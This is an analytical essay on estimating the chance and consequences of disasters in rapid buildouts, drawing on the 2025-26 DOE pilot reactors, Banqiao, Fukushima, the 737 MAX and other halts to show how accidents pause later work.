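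In August 1975 a typhoon stalled over the region. More than a metre of rain fell in a day at the centre of the storm, about three times what the designers had allowed for. Banqiao gave way early on August 8, and about 60 other dams failed in the same flood. Estimates of the death toll range from about 26,000, the official count of people who drowned, to about 230,000, which includes deaths from the famine and epidemics that followed. Chinese authorities kept the records secret for decades, which is one reason the estimates vary so much.

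The extreme rain was a major cause of the dam's failure. At its peak, the flood poured more than 10,000 cubic metres of water a second into the reservoir, while the outlets could release about 1,700. Even if 12 gates had raised the outflow in proportion, to about 4,100, water would still have come in more than twice as fast as it went out. More gates could have helped by lowering the reservoir earlier in the storm, but they might not have saved the dam.

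But the storm's rarity doesn't fully excuse the builders. The designers meant Banqiao to withstand a flood expected once in 1,000 years, but they estimated the size of that flood from too few years of data. Even if their estimate had been right, 100 dams in separate river basins would have an 87% chance of at least one such flood in 20 years. Real dams often share a basin, so one storm can strain them all at once and make several fail together even if they have no defect in common.

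A great many people also died for lack of preparation. Telephone lines failed, and most people downstream got no warning. If haste and ignored advice caused between a tenth and a half of the deaths, which is only a guess, they killed between 2,600 and 115,000 people. Banqiao is good evidence that one disaster can outweigh every other harm in a buildout, but it is almost no help in estimating p.

### What five clean starts prove

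Today, the risk of a rare disaster matters most for nuclear reactors. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy (DOE) to approve at least three privately built test reactors, with the goal of having them critical (sustaining a chain reaction) by July 4, 2026. The department chose 11 projects for this Reactor Pilot Program and authorizes the reactors itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which normally licenses commercial reactors, only advises.

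The programme beat its deadline. According to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026), reactors built by Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics became critical between early June and the early hours of July 4. A fifth reactor, Oklo's Groves in Texas, had become critical by August 6 and was the first on private land (Patel, *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, 2026). No accident at any of the five had become public by early December.

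Two fast projects without a disaster, Wilhelmshaven and I-95, give a 95% upper limit of about 78% on the chance of a disaster per project. For five independent units without an accident, the limit is the accident probability per unit, p, at which all five would avoid an accident only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, so five accident-free starts are compatible with an accident at almost every second unit. A limit of 0.5% would require about 600 units without an accident.

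Operating time gives an equally weak limit. If all five reactors had run continuously since first criticality, which they did not, they would have had about 2.2 reactor-years by early December. With no accidents, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is roughly three divided by the operating time, or 1.4 accidents per reactor-year. The NRC has long used a benchmark for large plants of at most one badly damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. Demonstrating that from a clean record alone would take at least about 30,000 reactor-years.

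None of this means that the reactors are dangerous. The 45% figure is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate, and a risk that high would be absurd for a small test reactor. Most engineers would assume a low risk based on physics and earlier reactors, and the five starts add almost no evidence for that assumption.

### What a zero-power test leaves out

The record is even weaker evidence because most of the reactors have hardly run. The first to start, Antares' Mark-0, produced essentially no measurable energy, according to Idaho National Laboratory director John Wagner, quoted in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026). Wagner says this "zero-power criticality" proves that the system works and is the basis for every later step, but he clearly distinguishes it from full-power operation. The Department of Energy (2026) went further when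 it announced the test, writing that it "confirms that the reactor can operate safely".

Wagner's description is better. A reactor accident threatens people nearby if the core contains a large stock of radioactive fission products and there is enough heat or pressure to drive them out. Both build up as a reactor runs at power. The fission products keep producing heat after shutdown, and this heat melted three cores at Fukushima in 2011 when the cooling failed.

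A zero-power test checks the physicists' calculations, the control rods, the instruments and the crew's startup procedure. Because a reactor at zero power produces very little heat and very few fission products, the test can't show whether the coolant can carry away heat, whether seals hold when hot, or whether the fuel still traps fission products after months of use.

A reactor accident can kill the crew even at low power. In 1961 three men died at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho that had been shut down for the holidays, when one of them pulled a control rod too far out and the power surged. Starting a reactor at zero power without an accident is some evidence against that kind of accident, but almost none against a release caused by overheating.

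Valar's reactor, Ward 250, has gone somewhat further. By late June it was producing tens of kilowatts of heat (Michigan Public's *Red, white and glowing blue*, 2026), and on July 1 the company used it to run a single Nvidia chip (NPR's *A startup wants to build a massive nuclear-powered data center*, 2026). But a large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, about 30,000 times Ward 250's rated 100 kilowatts.

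The next reactor, Radiant's Kaleidos, should provide a better test. It fits in a shipping container and is designed to produce 3 megawatts of heat. Joule Post's *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab* (2026) dates its startup authorization to December 4, after a readiness review of more than three weeks. On December 7 the core was half loaded and not yet critical, according to World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026). Radiant expects the reactor to reach 1 megawatt of heat by the end of the year, then full power and temperature, and finally to run at full power for at least 150 hours without an operator intervening.

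That run would show whether the cooling works as designed, which none of the five has shown at that scale, but it would add less than 0.02 reactor-years of operating experience.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows roughly how much a clean record should change an estimate. Suppose someone thinks the risk per unit is equally likely to be 0.5%, as a supporter might say, or 10%, as a harsh critic might. The chance of five clean runs is 98% at the lower risk and 59% at the higher. After five clean runs, the probability that the supporter's figure is right rises from 50% to 62%. If the runs would almost certainly have been clean in either case, as with a release at zero power, the probability should stay at about 50%.

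### The rules behind the programme

The department rewrote its safety rules for these reactors during 2025 and shared them with the companies but not the public. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed the change in January and found that the department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original. It replaced seven security directives, totaling over 500 pages, with one of 23 pages. The department published the new orders about a month after NPR's report (NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026)).

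Some of the specific cuts matter more for estimating p than the page counts do, since a long rule can be useless. The orders no longer require a named engineer to be responsible for each critical safety system. They also drop the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limit. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, told NPR that this principle was worth reconsidering because some managers had applied it too strictly, but she criticized the weaker environmental rules and the secrecy.

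Two other cuts make a clean record harder to interpret. The new orders require less record-keeping, and they raise the dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation is required. A programme with the same number of mishaps would therefore report fewer.

Next, on February 2, 2026, the department created a categorical exclusion from NEPA that can let advanced reactors skip the environmental study. It decides case by case and can grant the exclusion only if the fuel, design, operating plans and stock of fission products sufficiently reduce the risk to people outside the site, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors* (2026). The builder must also show that it can manage its waste.

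Michigan Public's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026) reports that the law typically required a written public assessment of what a nuclear accident might do. Without that document, outsiders lack the figures they would need to check an official estimate of p or of the harm from a release, although its absence does not make a reactor more likely to fail.

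### The case for the reactors and the case against

The department says cutting unnecessary rules will speed up innovation "without jeopardizing safety". The reactors did get a safety review. Each company must submit a preliminary and then a final safety analysis, in steps similar to the NRC's. In January, about 30 experts from the department and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing the designs. Before Radiant could load fuel, reviewers interviewed its operators and ran them through simulated emergencies. The estimate therefore has to account for a compressed safety analysis and an environmental study that was or could be bypassed.

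Supporters also point to the reactors' small size. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer, told Michigan Public (*Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*, 2025) that a smaller reactor has a less severe worst case. Several of the designs also use fuel made of coated uranium grains, which resists melting at higher temperatures than ordinary fuel does. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute considers the NEPA exclusion appropriate for some of the reactors because earlier reactors the department built had no significant environmental effects.

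Isaiah Taylor, Valar's chief executive, argues that testing real machines improves safety over time. Jordan Bramble of Antares adds that companies have to build prototypes before commercial reactors, and that the department has decades of experience with prototypes. Testing a prototype at an isolated site lets engineers find a common defect before they copy it, so both arguments are sound, though incomplete.

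Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the programme, answers that any reactor can have a severe accident, however safe it looks on paper, and that even a small reactor can endanger people nearby if nobody has planned for an emergency. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, says of the programme, "This is how to have an accident." The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) objects that vague standards leave too much to the companies.

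This dispute is partly about two different quantities, how much radioactive material a reactor can release and how often it will fail. A small core limits the first but is little guide to the second. Lyman and Macfarlane have a strong point about frequency, because a fixed deadline puts pressure on reviewers and the agency that promotes the reactors also judges them. In 1975 Congress split those two jobs for commercial reactors by creating the NRC. The department says its team for speeding up applications has no authority over safety reviewers, though each team member reports directly to the energy secretary.

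Neither side has measured p. This matters less for the first few units, and the supporters have the stronger argument there, because a bad accident at a 100-kilowatt reactor in the desert would probably harm few people outside the site.

A small added risk per reactor matters more when companies build many copies. Radiant is building a factory to produce about 50 reactors a year, and Valar wants to put 456 at a single site in Utah. If each reactor had an added 0.5% risk of an accident, and those risks were independent, 456 reactors would have a 90% chance of at least one accident. The Utah reactors would also be much larger than Ward 250, the test unit. *Details emerge on Valar's Utah plans* (nuclear-news, 2026) calculates that each would need to produce at least 21 megawatts of electricity, more than 200 times Ward 250's rated heat output.

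Those commercial units would normally need an NRC licence, and how Valar will seek one is unclear. But the NRC has said that if the department's analysis is sound, the agency "will build on that work, not repeat it". In October it completed a rule that lets applicants use the department's test data (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*).

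Reusing good data is sensible, but a mistake in the first analysis could pass into every copy, so Macfarlane wants the NRC to do its own analysis. The NRC has caught gaps before. In 2022 it rejected Oklo's application for a different reactor, the Aurora, because the company had not adequately described the reactor's possible accidents. Oklo says it has continued that work and will seek an NRC licence for the first Aurora.

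### How experts set p without data

Engineers often estimate the chance of a disaster nobody has seen by breaking it into steps they have seen. Suppose a crew overfills an ammonia tank about once in ten years. The tank bursts only if the automatic shutoff and the relief valve both fail, each of which happens one time in 100. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one burst tank in 100,000 tank-years.

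The multiplication is right only if the two devices fail independently. If a contractor's mistake disables both devices on one tank in 1,000, this alone would cause 0.1 × 0.001 bursts per tank-year, or one in 10,000 tank-years. The total risk is then about ten times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from a mistake that an inspector could have found.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC, applied this method to American power plants and estimated about one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. Since then, at least five power reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the actual rate is nearer one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because the study did not cover Soviet or Japanese plants. Still, a single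 tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns, and such calculations tend to miss shared causes like that.

A second method starts from the record of similar projects. Chinese officials counted about 3,500 dam failures between 1954 and 2005, equal to about 4% of the country's roughly 87,000 dams. That rate is a much better starting point for a hastily built dam than Banqiao alone. Most of those dams were small, so an estimator would have to adjust the figure for size, age and design. Near misses can also help, as the cracks in the welded ships did.

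The remaining method is to ask people, and the answer depends heavily on who is asked. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test expert judgements. Experts first give ranges for quantities whose true values only the organizer knows. On the real question, the organizer gives more weight to experts whose ranges contained the true values about as often as their stated confidence implied. This exposes overconfidence, but an expert who does well on pump failures may still know little about a new kind of reactor. An estimator should at least collect each expert's answers before the experts hear each other, and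 include people whose jobs do not depend on the schedule.

### How to present the range

Nobody knows p well enough to justify a single value. For the hypothetical buildout of 100 sites, a reasonable illustrative range is 0.05% to 5%, or ten times below to ten times above 0.5%.

| Added risk per site | Expected disasters at 100 sites | Chance of at least one at 100 sites | Chance of at least one at 1,000 sites |
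|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 5 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

At 100 sites, the chance of a disaster depends almost entirely on p. At 1,000 sites, the chance is substantial even at the lowest value of p, so planners of a very large buildout can justify preparing for a disaster with a less precise estimate of p.

Someone who wants one number should calculate the chance for each value of p and then average the results. If the three values are equally likely, the average chance at 100 sites is 48%. Averaging the values of p first gives 1.85%, and putting that into the formula gives 84%. That is far too high because the calculation assumes each site has its own separate value of p, when all the sites share one unknown value.

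The size of the disaster and the chance of a common defect each need their own range. If a typical disaster would kill 50 people, the expected toll at the middle value of p is 25 deaths, about four times the six additional deaths from ordinary accidents. Yet the most likely outcome, with a probability of 61%, is that no disaster happens. If the whole risk came from the flawed tank design instead, the expected toll would still be 25, but there would be a 95% chance of no deaths and a 5% chance of about 500.

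## Judge whether an accident would halt the work, and for how long

If an ammonia tank bursts at one of 100 sites, the other 99 can usually keep working. They stop only if the accident destroyed something they need or someone decides they should stop. The estimate should include the chance that a serious accident causes such a halt and how many months the halt would last.

### How one accident stops other sites

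The simplest way for an accident to halt the work is to destroy something the work needs. If an explosion destroys the only factory that makes a certain valve, every site waiting for that valve stops until someone rebuilds the factory or finds another supplier.

An accident at one site can halt work at undamaged sites that share its design. If all 100 sites bought the same tank and one bursts, the other owners won't know whether theirs will burst too until engineers find the cause. Cautious owners will empty their tanks and wait, and the wait will be longer if the cause is hard to find.

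A regulator can also order a stop, even at sites that have little in common with the one that failed, as the US government did after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The length of the delay depends on what the order covers. A ban on operating finished plants stops their output immediately, but a freeze on approving new projects may not slow construction for months, because crews still have approved projects to build.

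Insurers and lenders can stop work without any legal power over it. A contractor who cannot insure a site will usually not send anyone there, and a bank that no longer trusts a design can stop paying out a loan. Workers can also refuse to continue. Several of these pressures often act at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a halt the accident caused.

| Accident | Missing or weak check | What stopped | How long | How the stop ended |
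|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzhou train collision, 2011 | Testing of new signalling equipment | Approval of new railways; also work on many lines, largely for lack of money | About 7 months for approvals | The cabinet allowed new projects |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Independent checks of flight software | All passenger flights of the model | 20 months in the United States | The regulator approved new software and pilot training |
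| South Korean battery fires, 2017–19 | Tests of complete installed systems | About half of all storage systems, and new orders | Months for many systems, over a year for some | The government set new safety rules and owners restarted gradually |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Protection against a large tsunami | All of Japan's reactors, one by one | Over four years until the first restart under new rules | A new regulator approved reactors individually |
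| Port Chicago explosion, 1944 | Training and safe loading procedures | One port | 7 days for barges, 7 weeks for ships | The Navy built a new pier |

### Wenzhou: a crash during a credit squeeze

On July 23, 2011, a Chinese high-speed train ran into another near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Railway Gazette reports that a fuse in the signalling equipment failed during a thunderstorm. A signal wrongly showed green, the control centre's display showed an occupied stretch of track as clear, and the dispatcher sent the second train ahead. According to Han (2012), official investigators found that the developer had never fully assessed or tested this type of equipment and that the railway ministry had let it into service too early.

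On August 10 China's cabinet suspended the approval of new railway projects. DTiNews reports that the authorities also cut train speeds and promised safety checks on every high-speed line in use or under construction. The freeze lasted about seven months, until the cabinet agreed the following March to start new projects again, according to Firstpost's *China to start urgently needed railway projects in 2012* (2012).

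The World's *Train slowdown* (2016) notes that crews could officially keep building the lines that already had approval. But in October 2011 Wang Mengshu, a tunnel engineer, disclosed that work had stopped on about 10,000 km of high-speed line because the money had run out. The ministry invested 48.3% less in the first four months of 2012 than in the same period a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Rail cautiously gains speed* (2012).

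The crash caused only part of this. In Xin (2011), *Putting high-speed travel back on track*, Wang attributes the banks' refusal to lend to both the ministry's damaged reputation after the crash and the government's tight monetary policy. Insiders told Xin that the funding problem had begun at the start of the year, and one company that helped obtain land permits had received no high-speed work since then. The government had also removed the railways minister for corruption in February. Gulf News' *Rail bonds head for longest losing streak since 2008*, published two days after the crash, reports that many banks had already reached their limits on lending to the ministry.

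The restart also suggests that construction had stopped mainly for lack of money. In November 2011 the central government gave the ministry 200 billion yuan to pay its creditors. *Railway construction getting back on track* (Xin, 2012) reports that crews would resume work on 6,000 km of halted projects that year as funds arrived. An estimator should attribute to the crash the seven-month freeze on approvals but only a modest share of the stopped construction.

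The number of deaths does not explain the freeze either. Yang and Cao (2012) note in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* that a train crash in 2008 killed 72 people. That crash led to no comparable freeze, and later that year the government sped up railway building to stimulate the economy.

Yang and Cao predicted that the Wenzhou crash was unlikely to change China's high-speed plan, and they were largely right. The network passed 50,000 km in December 2025 (Luo, 2025), compared with about 7,500 km of lines running at 200 km/h or more at the end of 2010. However, the top speed did not return to 350 km/h until 2017 (Bach, 2017, *China Just Relaunched the World's Fastest Train*).

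### The 737 MAX: one crash was not enough

Boeing's 737 MAX passenger jet entered service in May 2017. Its new software could push the nose down automatically, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorized some Boeing employees to check the company's work on the agency's behalf. A congressional summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), lists multiple times these employees failed to warn the FAA of possible problems. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, while federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four.

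The full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), comes from the Democratic majority's staff on the House transportation committee. It acknowledges that Boeing and the FAA thought the certification followed the rules. That may be true, since the rules allowed the delegation, but the delegated checks still count as bypassed in the estimate.

The chance of a halt can be low after one accident but close to certain after a second similar one. Regulators did not ground Boeing's 737 MAX after its first crash. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. That December, the agency estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the planes fly in the meantime. After the second crash, China grounded them within a day and European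 regulators followed. The FAA was among the last to act, on March 13.

The American grounding lasted until November 2020, much longer than Boeing had expected. Engineers who re-examined the plane found problems that had not caused the crashes, including some with its flight computer and wiring. A buildout that skipped design approval could face the same delay, because the investigation of the first accident may be the first time anyone outside the company looks closely at the design.

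Boeing also kept building the MAX for nine months after the grounding, until it had about 400 finished planes it could not deliver. It then stopped production from January to May 2020. In the hypothetical buildout, a ban on filling the ammonia tanks might let crews keep building for a while, with the builder paying for plants that earn nothing.

### South Korea: a halt without an agreed cause

Between August 2017 and May 2019, 23 battery-storage systems caught fire in South Korea. Such systems are rooms or containers of lithium-ion batteries that store electricity, and most of those that caught fire served wind and solar plants. Apparently none of the fires killed anyone. But the authorities asked owners to take their systems offline until they knew more, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Korea's ESS fires*.

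By March 2019, 765 systems were out of use, about half the national total. The Korea Times (2019) reports that 522 of 1,490 systems were still idle at the end of April, and that manufacturers were receiving no orders. Investigators had listed 76 possible causes and tested 53 of them.

In June the industry ministry blamed the fires on inadequate battery protection, unsuitable operating environments, faulty installation and problems with whole systems, and ordered extra safety measures, according to Recharge's *Safety crackdown after string of fires hit wind and solar batteries*. pv magazine's *What's behind South Korea's battery fire accidents* (2023) reports that installers had sometimes combined control equipment from several manufacturers that was not designed to work together. An outside test of each complete system before use might have caught this.

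The market was supposed to recover by the third quarter of 2019, but more systems burned. An analyst at BloombergNEF told pv magazine (2019) that South Korea would install only about a quarter as much storage that year as in 2018. CDRinfo reports that a second official inquiry found that some of the new fires had started inside the batteries, whereas the first had mostly blamed external problems. The manufacturers rejected the new finding, according to ETNews. *One in Five ESS Nationwide is Shut Down* (The Asia Business Daily, 2020) reports that 436 of 2,373 systems were still shut down in October 2020.

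An official explanation can therefore end a halt officially without persuading anyone to buy or switch on the equipment. Lenders were probably part of the problem. DNV GL investigated one of the fires, and its *South Korean energy storage facilities must focus more on monitoring and prevention* (2019) announces a follow-up project on criteria for "bankability", meaning whether a system is safe enough for banks to finance. It does not show how many loans banks refused.

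### Japan: a halt that killed people

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site, far above its defences, but had not raised them. It reported this estimate to the regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, only four days before the disaster.

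The rest of Japan's reactors shut down gradually, without a single order. The prime minister asked one plant to close. The others stopped for routine inspections, due about every 13 months, and in most cases local leaders would not agree to a restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and the first restart under new safety rules came in August 2015. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted.

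Power companies replaced the lost electricity largely with imported fuel and raised their prices, much more in some regions than in others. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* describes how the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to study the effect on deaths. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, compared with about 1,232 from the evacuation around the plant. Those cities held 28% of the population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere.

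Whether the shutdown saved lives on balance also depends on how many deaths it prevented. Running fifty reactors for four years would have added 200 reactor-years, or 0.05 expected meltdowns at the worldwide rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The evacuation at Fukushima caused about 410 deaths per melted core, so the shutdown would have prevented about 20 deaths. To offset the 1,280 deaths in the cities, Japan's reactors would have needed to be roughly 60 times as risky as average. Earthquakes and a weak regulator probably did make them riskier than average, but 60 times is a lot. The calculation leaves out contaminated land and the disruption of evacuees' lives.

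If a halt cuts off something people need, the estimate should include the deaths it causes as well as the length of the delay. Shutting down a power plant or a medicine factory, for example, could kill more people than the accident.

China responded less severely to the same disaster. It suspended approvals of new reactors from March 2011 to October 2012, about 19 months, and delayed a few that were about to start construction. It kept its working reactors running and continued building 25 more, according to World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants*.

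### Port Chicago: loading resumed within a week

On the night of July 17, 1944, ammunition exploded at Port Chicago, a Navy loading port near San Francisco, and destroyed two ships and the pier. The U.S. Navy's *War Diaries, Port Chicago Naval Magazine* (1944) count 319 dead, while later Navy histories, including Naval History and Heritage Command's *Port Chicago Naval Magazine Explosion*, give 320. Most of the dead were Black sailors. Navy investigators never found the exact cause, but they concluded that pressure to load more had led the command to override basic safety procedures.

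Officers had planned the repairs and hired contractors by July 19, two days before the court of inquiry first met. Sailors were loading barges again on July 24, a week after the explosion. The first ship berth, at a new pier, opened on September 6, according to the U.S. Navy's *War Time History of U.S. Naval Magazine, Port Chicago, California* (1945).

Combining the two Navy documents gives a rough estimate of the lost output. Port Chicago loaded about 21,000 tons of ammunition a month in 1944 before the explosion. At that rate, it would have loaded about 35,000 tons in the seven weeks it went without ships. From September to December it loaded at about the old rate, and in 1945 it loaded more than twice as much per month.

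Loading continued elsewhere. Within about two weeks of the explosion, the Navy had sent on 145 of the 218 railway cars of ammunition that had been at Port Chicago, some of them to other loading points. On August 9, just over three weeks after the explosion, officers ordered survivors to load a ship at the nearby Mare Island depot. More than 300 men refused and, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Port Chicago Disaster, 17 July 1944*, asked for proper training first. Most gave in after an admiral threatened them with mutiny charges, and a court-martial sentenced the remaining 50 to between eight and 15 years in prison.

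The Navy could absorb the loss partly because it had spare capacity. The court of inquiry's *Finding of Facts* notes that too few ships had been arriving at Port Chicago to use it fully. Earlier safety decisions also helped. Planners had put the port in a thinly populated area and spread the railway cars among barricaded sidings, and none of the ammunition in the 218 cars exploded. If it had, the repairs would have taken much longer. A buildout that skips siting review gives up this protection.

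At Port Chicago, the Navy owned the port, paid for the repairs, investigated the explosion and tried the men who refused to work. In peacetime, a bank, an insurer or an outside regulator might have insisted on finding the cause before anyone loaded another ship. The Navy also needed the ammunition urgently, because American troops were fighting in the Mariana Islands that month. Across the war economy, ordinary injuries took too little working time to slow production much.

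### Conditions that favour a halt

A halt seems more likely if the cause of the accident is visible, other sites share the design, a substitute is available, an authority can order a stop, and waiting would do little harm. None of these conditions holds in all of the cases.

An accident has to be visible to halt work, but the halt is probably shorter when the cause is clear, because officials have something definite to act on. At Wenzhou, they had a faulty signal. In South Korea, nobody could agree on why the batteries burned, and the uncertainty kept systems switched off.

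The MAX is the best example of a shared design, since every plane had the same software. The shared-design condition may also explain why the 2008 train crash in China had so little effect on construction. That train had been going too fast on an ordinary line, while the Wenzhou crash raised doubts about new equipment. But Japan's reactors all stopped, even though they were of two main types and many were quite unlike those at Fukushima. They were all in a country with frequent earthquakes, under a regulator that people no longer trusted. An estimator should therefore ask whether officials and neighbours would believe that the same accident could happen at other sites, even if engineers would disagree.

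An accident is more likely to halt work when there is a substitute for the product. Airlines could fly other planes instead of the MAX, and the Korean grid could manage without much of its storage, which made both halts easier to bear. A substitute for the damaged site, however, helps the rest of the programme carry on. The Navy kept shipping ammunition after the Port Chicago accident by using another port.

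An authority that can order a stop is neither necessary nor sufficient for an accident to halt work. The Navy fully controlled its ports and kept loading. Japan's reactors mostly stopped without an order, because restarting them required the agreement of people who would not give it. Anyone assessing a special zone with few rules should find out who could block a restart as well as who could order a halt. If the zone sells its products abroad, foreign regulators may also matter, as they did for the MAX.

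The idea that halts last longer when waiting does less harm fits Port Chicago, where delay would have done a lot of harm and the halt was short. It fits Japan badly, because the shutdown lasted for years even though it raised electricity prices for millions of people. Harm to the people who decide seems to explain these cases better than total harm does. Japanese governors who refused a restart did not pay for the imported fuel, and deaths from cold homes were hard to trace to their decision, whereas the Navy would have suffered from its own delay. With five cases and five conditions, though, it is easy to find an explanation that fits afterwards, so this is only a reasonable guess.

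In a buildout that doubles every year, a month's delay is a much bigger loss than in an ordinary industry. Port Chicago is the better comparison if the same government or company owns the sites, needs their output and controls the investigation, while the other four cases are better if residents, courts and lenders keep their usual powers.

### State the result as a probability and a range of months

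A useful forecast of how an accident would delay the programme includes the kind of accident, the work that would stop, the share of sites affected, the chance of the halt and its likely length. The chance and the length should be separate numbers, because a 10% chance of a 20-month halt and a certain two-month halt have the same average delay but call for different plans.

Suppose a burst tank kills 50 people at one of the 100 sites. The sites are in a zone that waives inspection, but the country has a free press and working courts. Most of the conditions favour a halt, so an estimator might put the chance that all sites stop operating at 60%, with a range from 30% to 85%. If they stop, the estimator might give a 50% chance to three months, 30% to seven months, as with the halt to approvals after Wenzhou, and 20% to 20 months, as with the MAX. The average is then nearly eight months, although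 three is the most likely length. A halt can also be permanent, as when the Australian government closed its insulation program.

To get the chance that a halt happens at all, let h be the chance that a disaster causes one. As before, p is the added risk of a disaster at each site and n is the number of sites. If the disasters are independent, and each has the same chance of causing a halt, the chance of at least one halt is:

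1 − (1 − p × h)^n

With p at 0.5% and h at 60%, this gives 26% for 100 sites. The lowest values (0.05% and 30%) give 1.5%, and the highest (5% and 85%) give 99%. Most of this range comes from p, so better evidence about the risk of a disaster would improve the estimate more than further study of how governments react.

The formula probably understates the chance of a halt when several disasters happen, because h rises after each one, as it did between the two MAX crashes. It also does not apply to a defect shared across sites. If there is a 5% chance that all the tanks share a flaw that would make about ten of them burst, the chance of a halt from this cause is close to 5%. But the halt would probably be long, because every site would need a new tank.

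Someone else could reasonably choose 40% or 75% for h, because five cases don't show what share of all comparable accidents led to a halt. Four of the five did stop work at many sites, but they are famous largely for that reason. If only 20 of 200 accidents had led to halts, someone who picked four well-known halts and one exception would get 80% instead of 10%.

A proper base rate would be the share of all accidents above a fixed size in one industry that led to a halt. Airliners are a good test case because their accident records are so complete. Since 1979, more than a hundred crashes worldwide have each killed over 100 people, but the FAA has grounded an entire airliner model after only a few accidents. It grounded the DC-10 for about five weeks in 1979, the Boeing 787 for about three months in 2013 after battery failures that killed nobody, and the MAX for 20 months.

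By that count, even a terrible crash very rarely grounds a model. But many crashes result from weather or pilots' mistakes and reveal nothing wrong with the design. For a hasty buildout, the relevant accidents are those that cast doubt on equipment used at many other sites. The share of these that lead to a halt is surely higher than the few percent for all large crashes.

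## Judge whether new rules and opposition would slow later building

After a halt ends, later projects may still take longer, cost more or never start because of new rules, redesigned equipment or residents who no longer accept sites nearby. This needs a separate estimate, because a long halt doesn't always lead to a lasting slowdown. After the Wenzhou crash, China froze railway approvals for seven months, but its high-speed network then grew more than sixfold. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island briefly shut only a handful of other American reactors, yet many people blame it for the end of American reactor building.

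### How to detect a lasting slowdown

An estimator can compare how many projects start each year, how long they take and what they cost, before and after an accident. But starts also fall when demand falls, and build times leave out abandoned projects, which are often the most delayed. Costs need adjusting for inflation, and economists often use the overnight cost, which excludes interest, as if the plant were built overnight.

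A comparison with a country or technology that had no accident helps separate the accident's effect from other causes. Suppose a country starts 20 plants a year before an accident and 10 a year afterward, while a similar country with no accident goes from 20 to 14. The first country would probably have dropped to 14 even without the accident, so the accident explains only the fall from 14 to 10, which is 29% rather than 50%.

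Comparing two countries shows an accident's effect on later building only if both were on similar paths beforehand and the accident affected only one of them. Famous accidents often frighten people in both countries, which makes the comparison understate the effect.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, then required changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans.

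But orders for new American reactors had already collapsed. Utilities ordered about 40 in 1973 and two in 1978, and never finished any ordered after 1974. Electricity demand grew about 7% a year until 1973 and less than half as fast afterward, so utilities needed far fewer plants.

Interest rates also rose sharply. If a utility borrows the cost of a plant in equal parts over ten years, interest adds about 26% to the bill at a rate of 5%. At 15%, roughly the rate utilities paid in 1981, it adds about 103%. High rates also made every delay more expensive, so it is impossible to neatly separate the harm caused by the new rules from the harm caused by interest rates.

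Construction costs were rising before the Three Mile Island accident too. A forum thread, *Three Mile Island (1979) doesn’t lead to decline of U.S. nuclear power*, quotes figures that appear to come from a 2016 history of reactor costs by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. They cover 48 reactors that builders started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Over that range of start dates, the overnight cost roughly tripled, from $600–$900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–$2,500.

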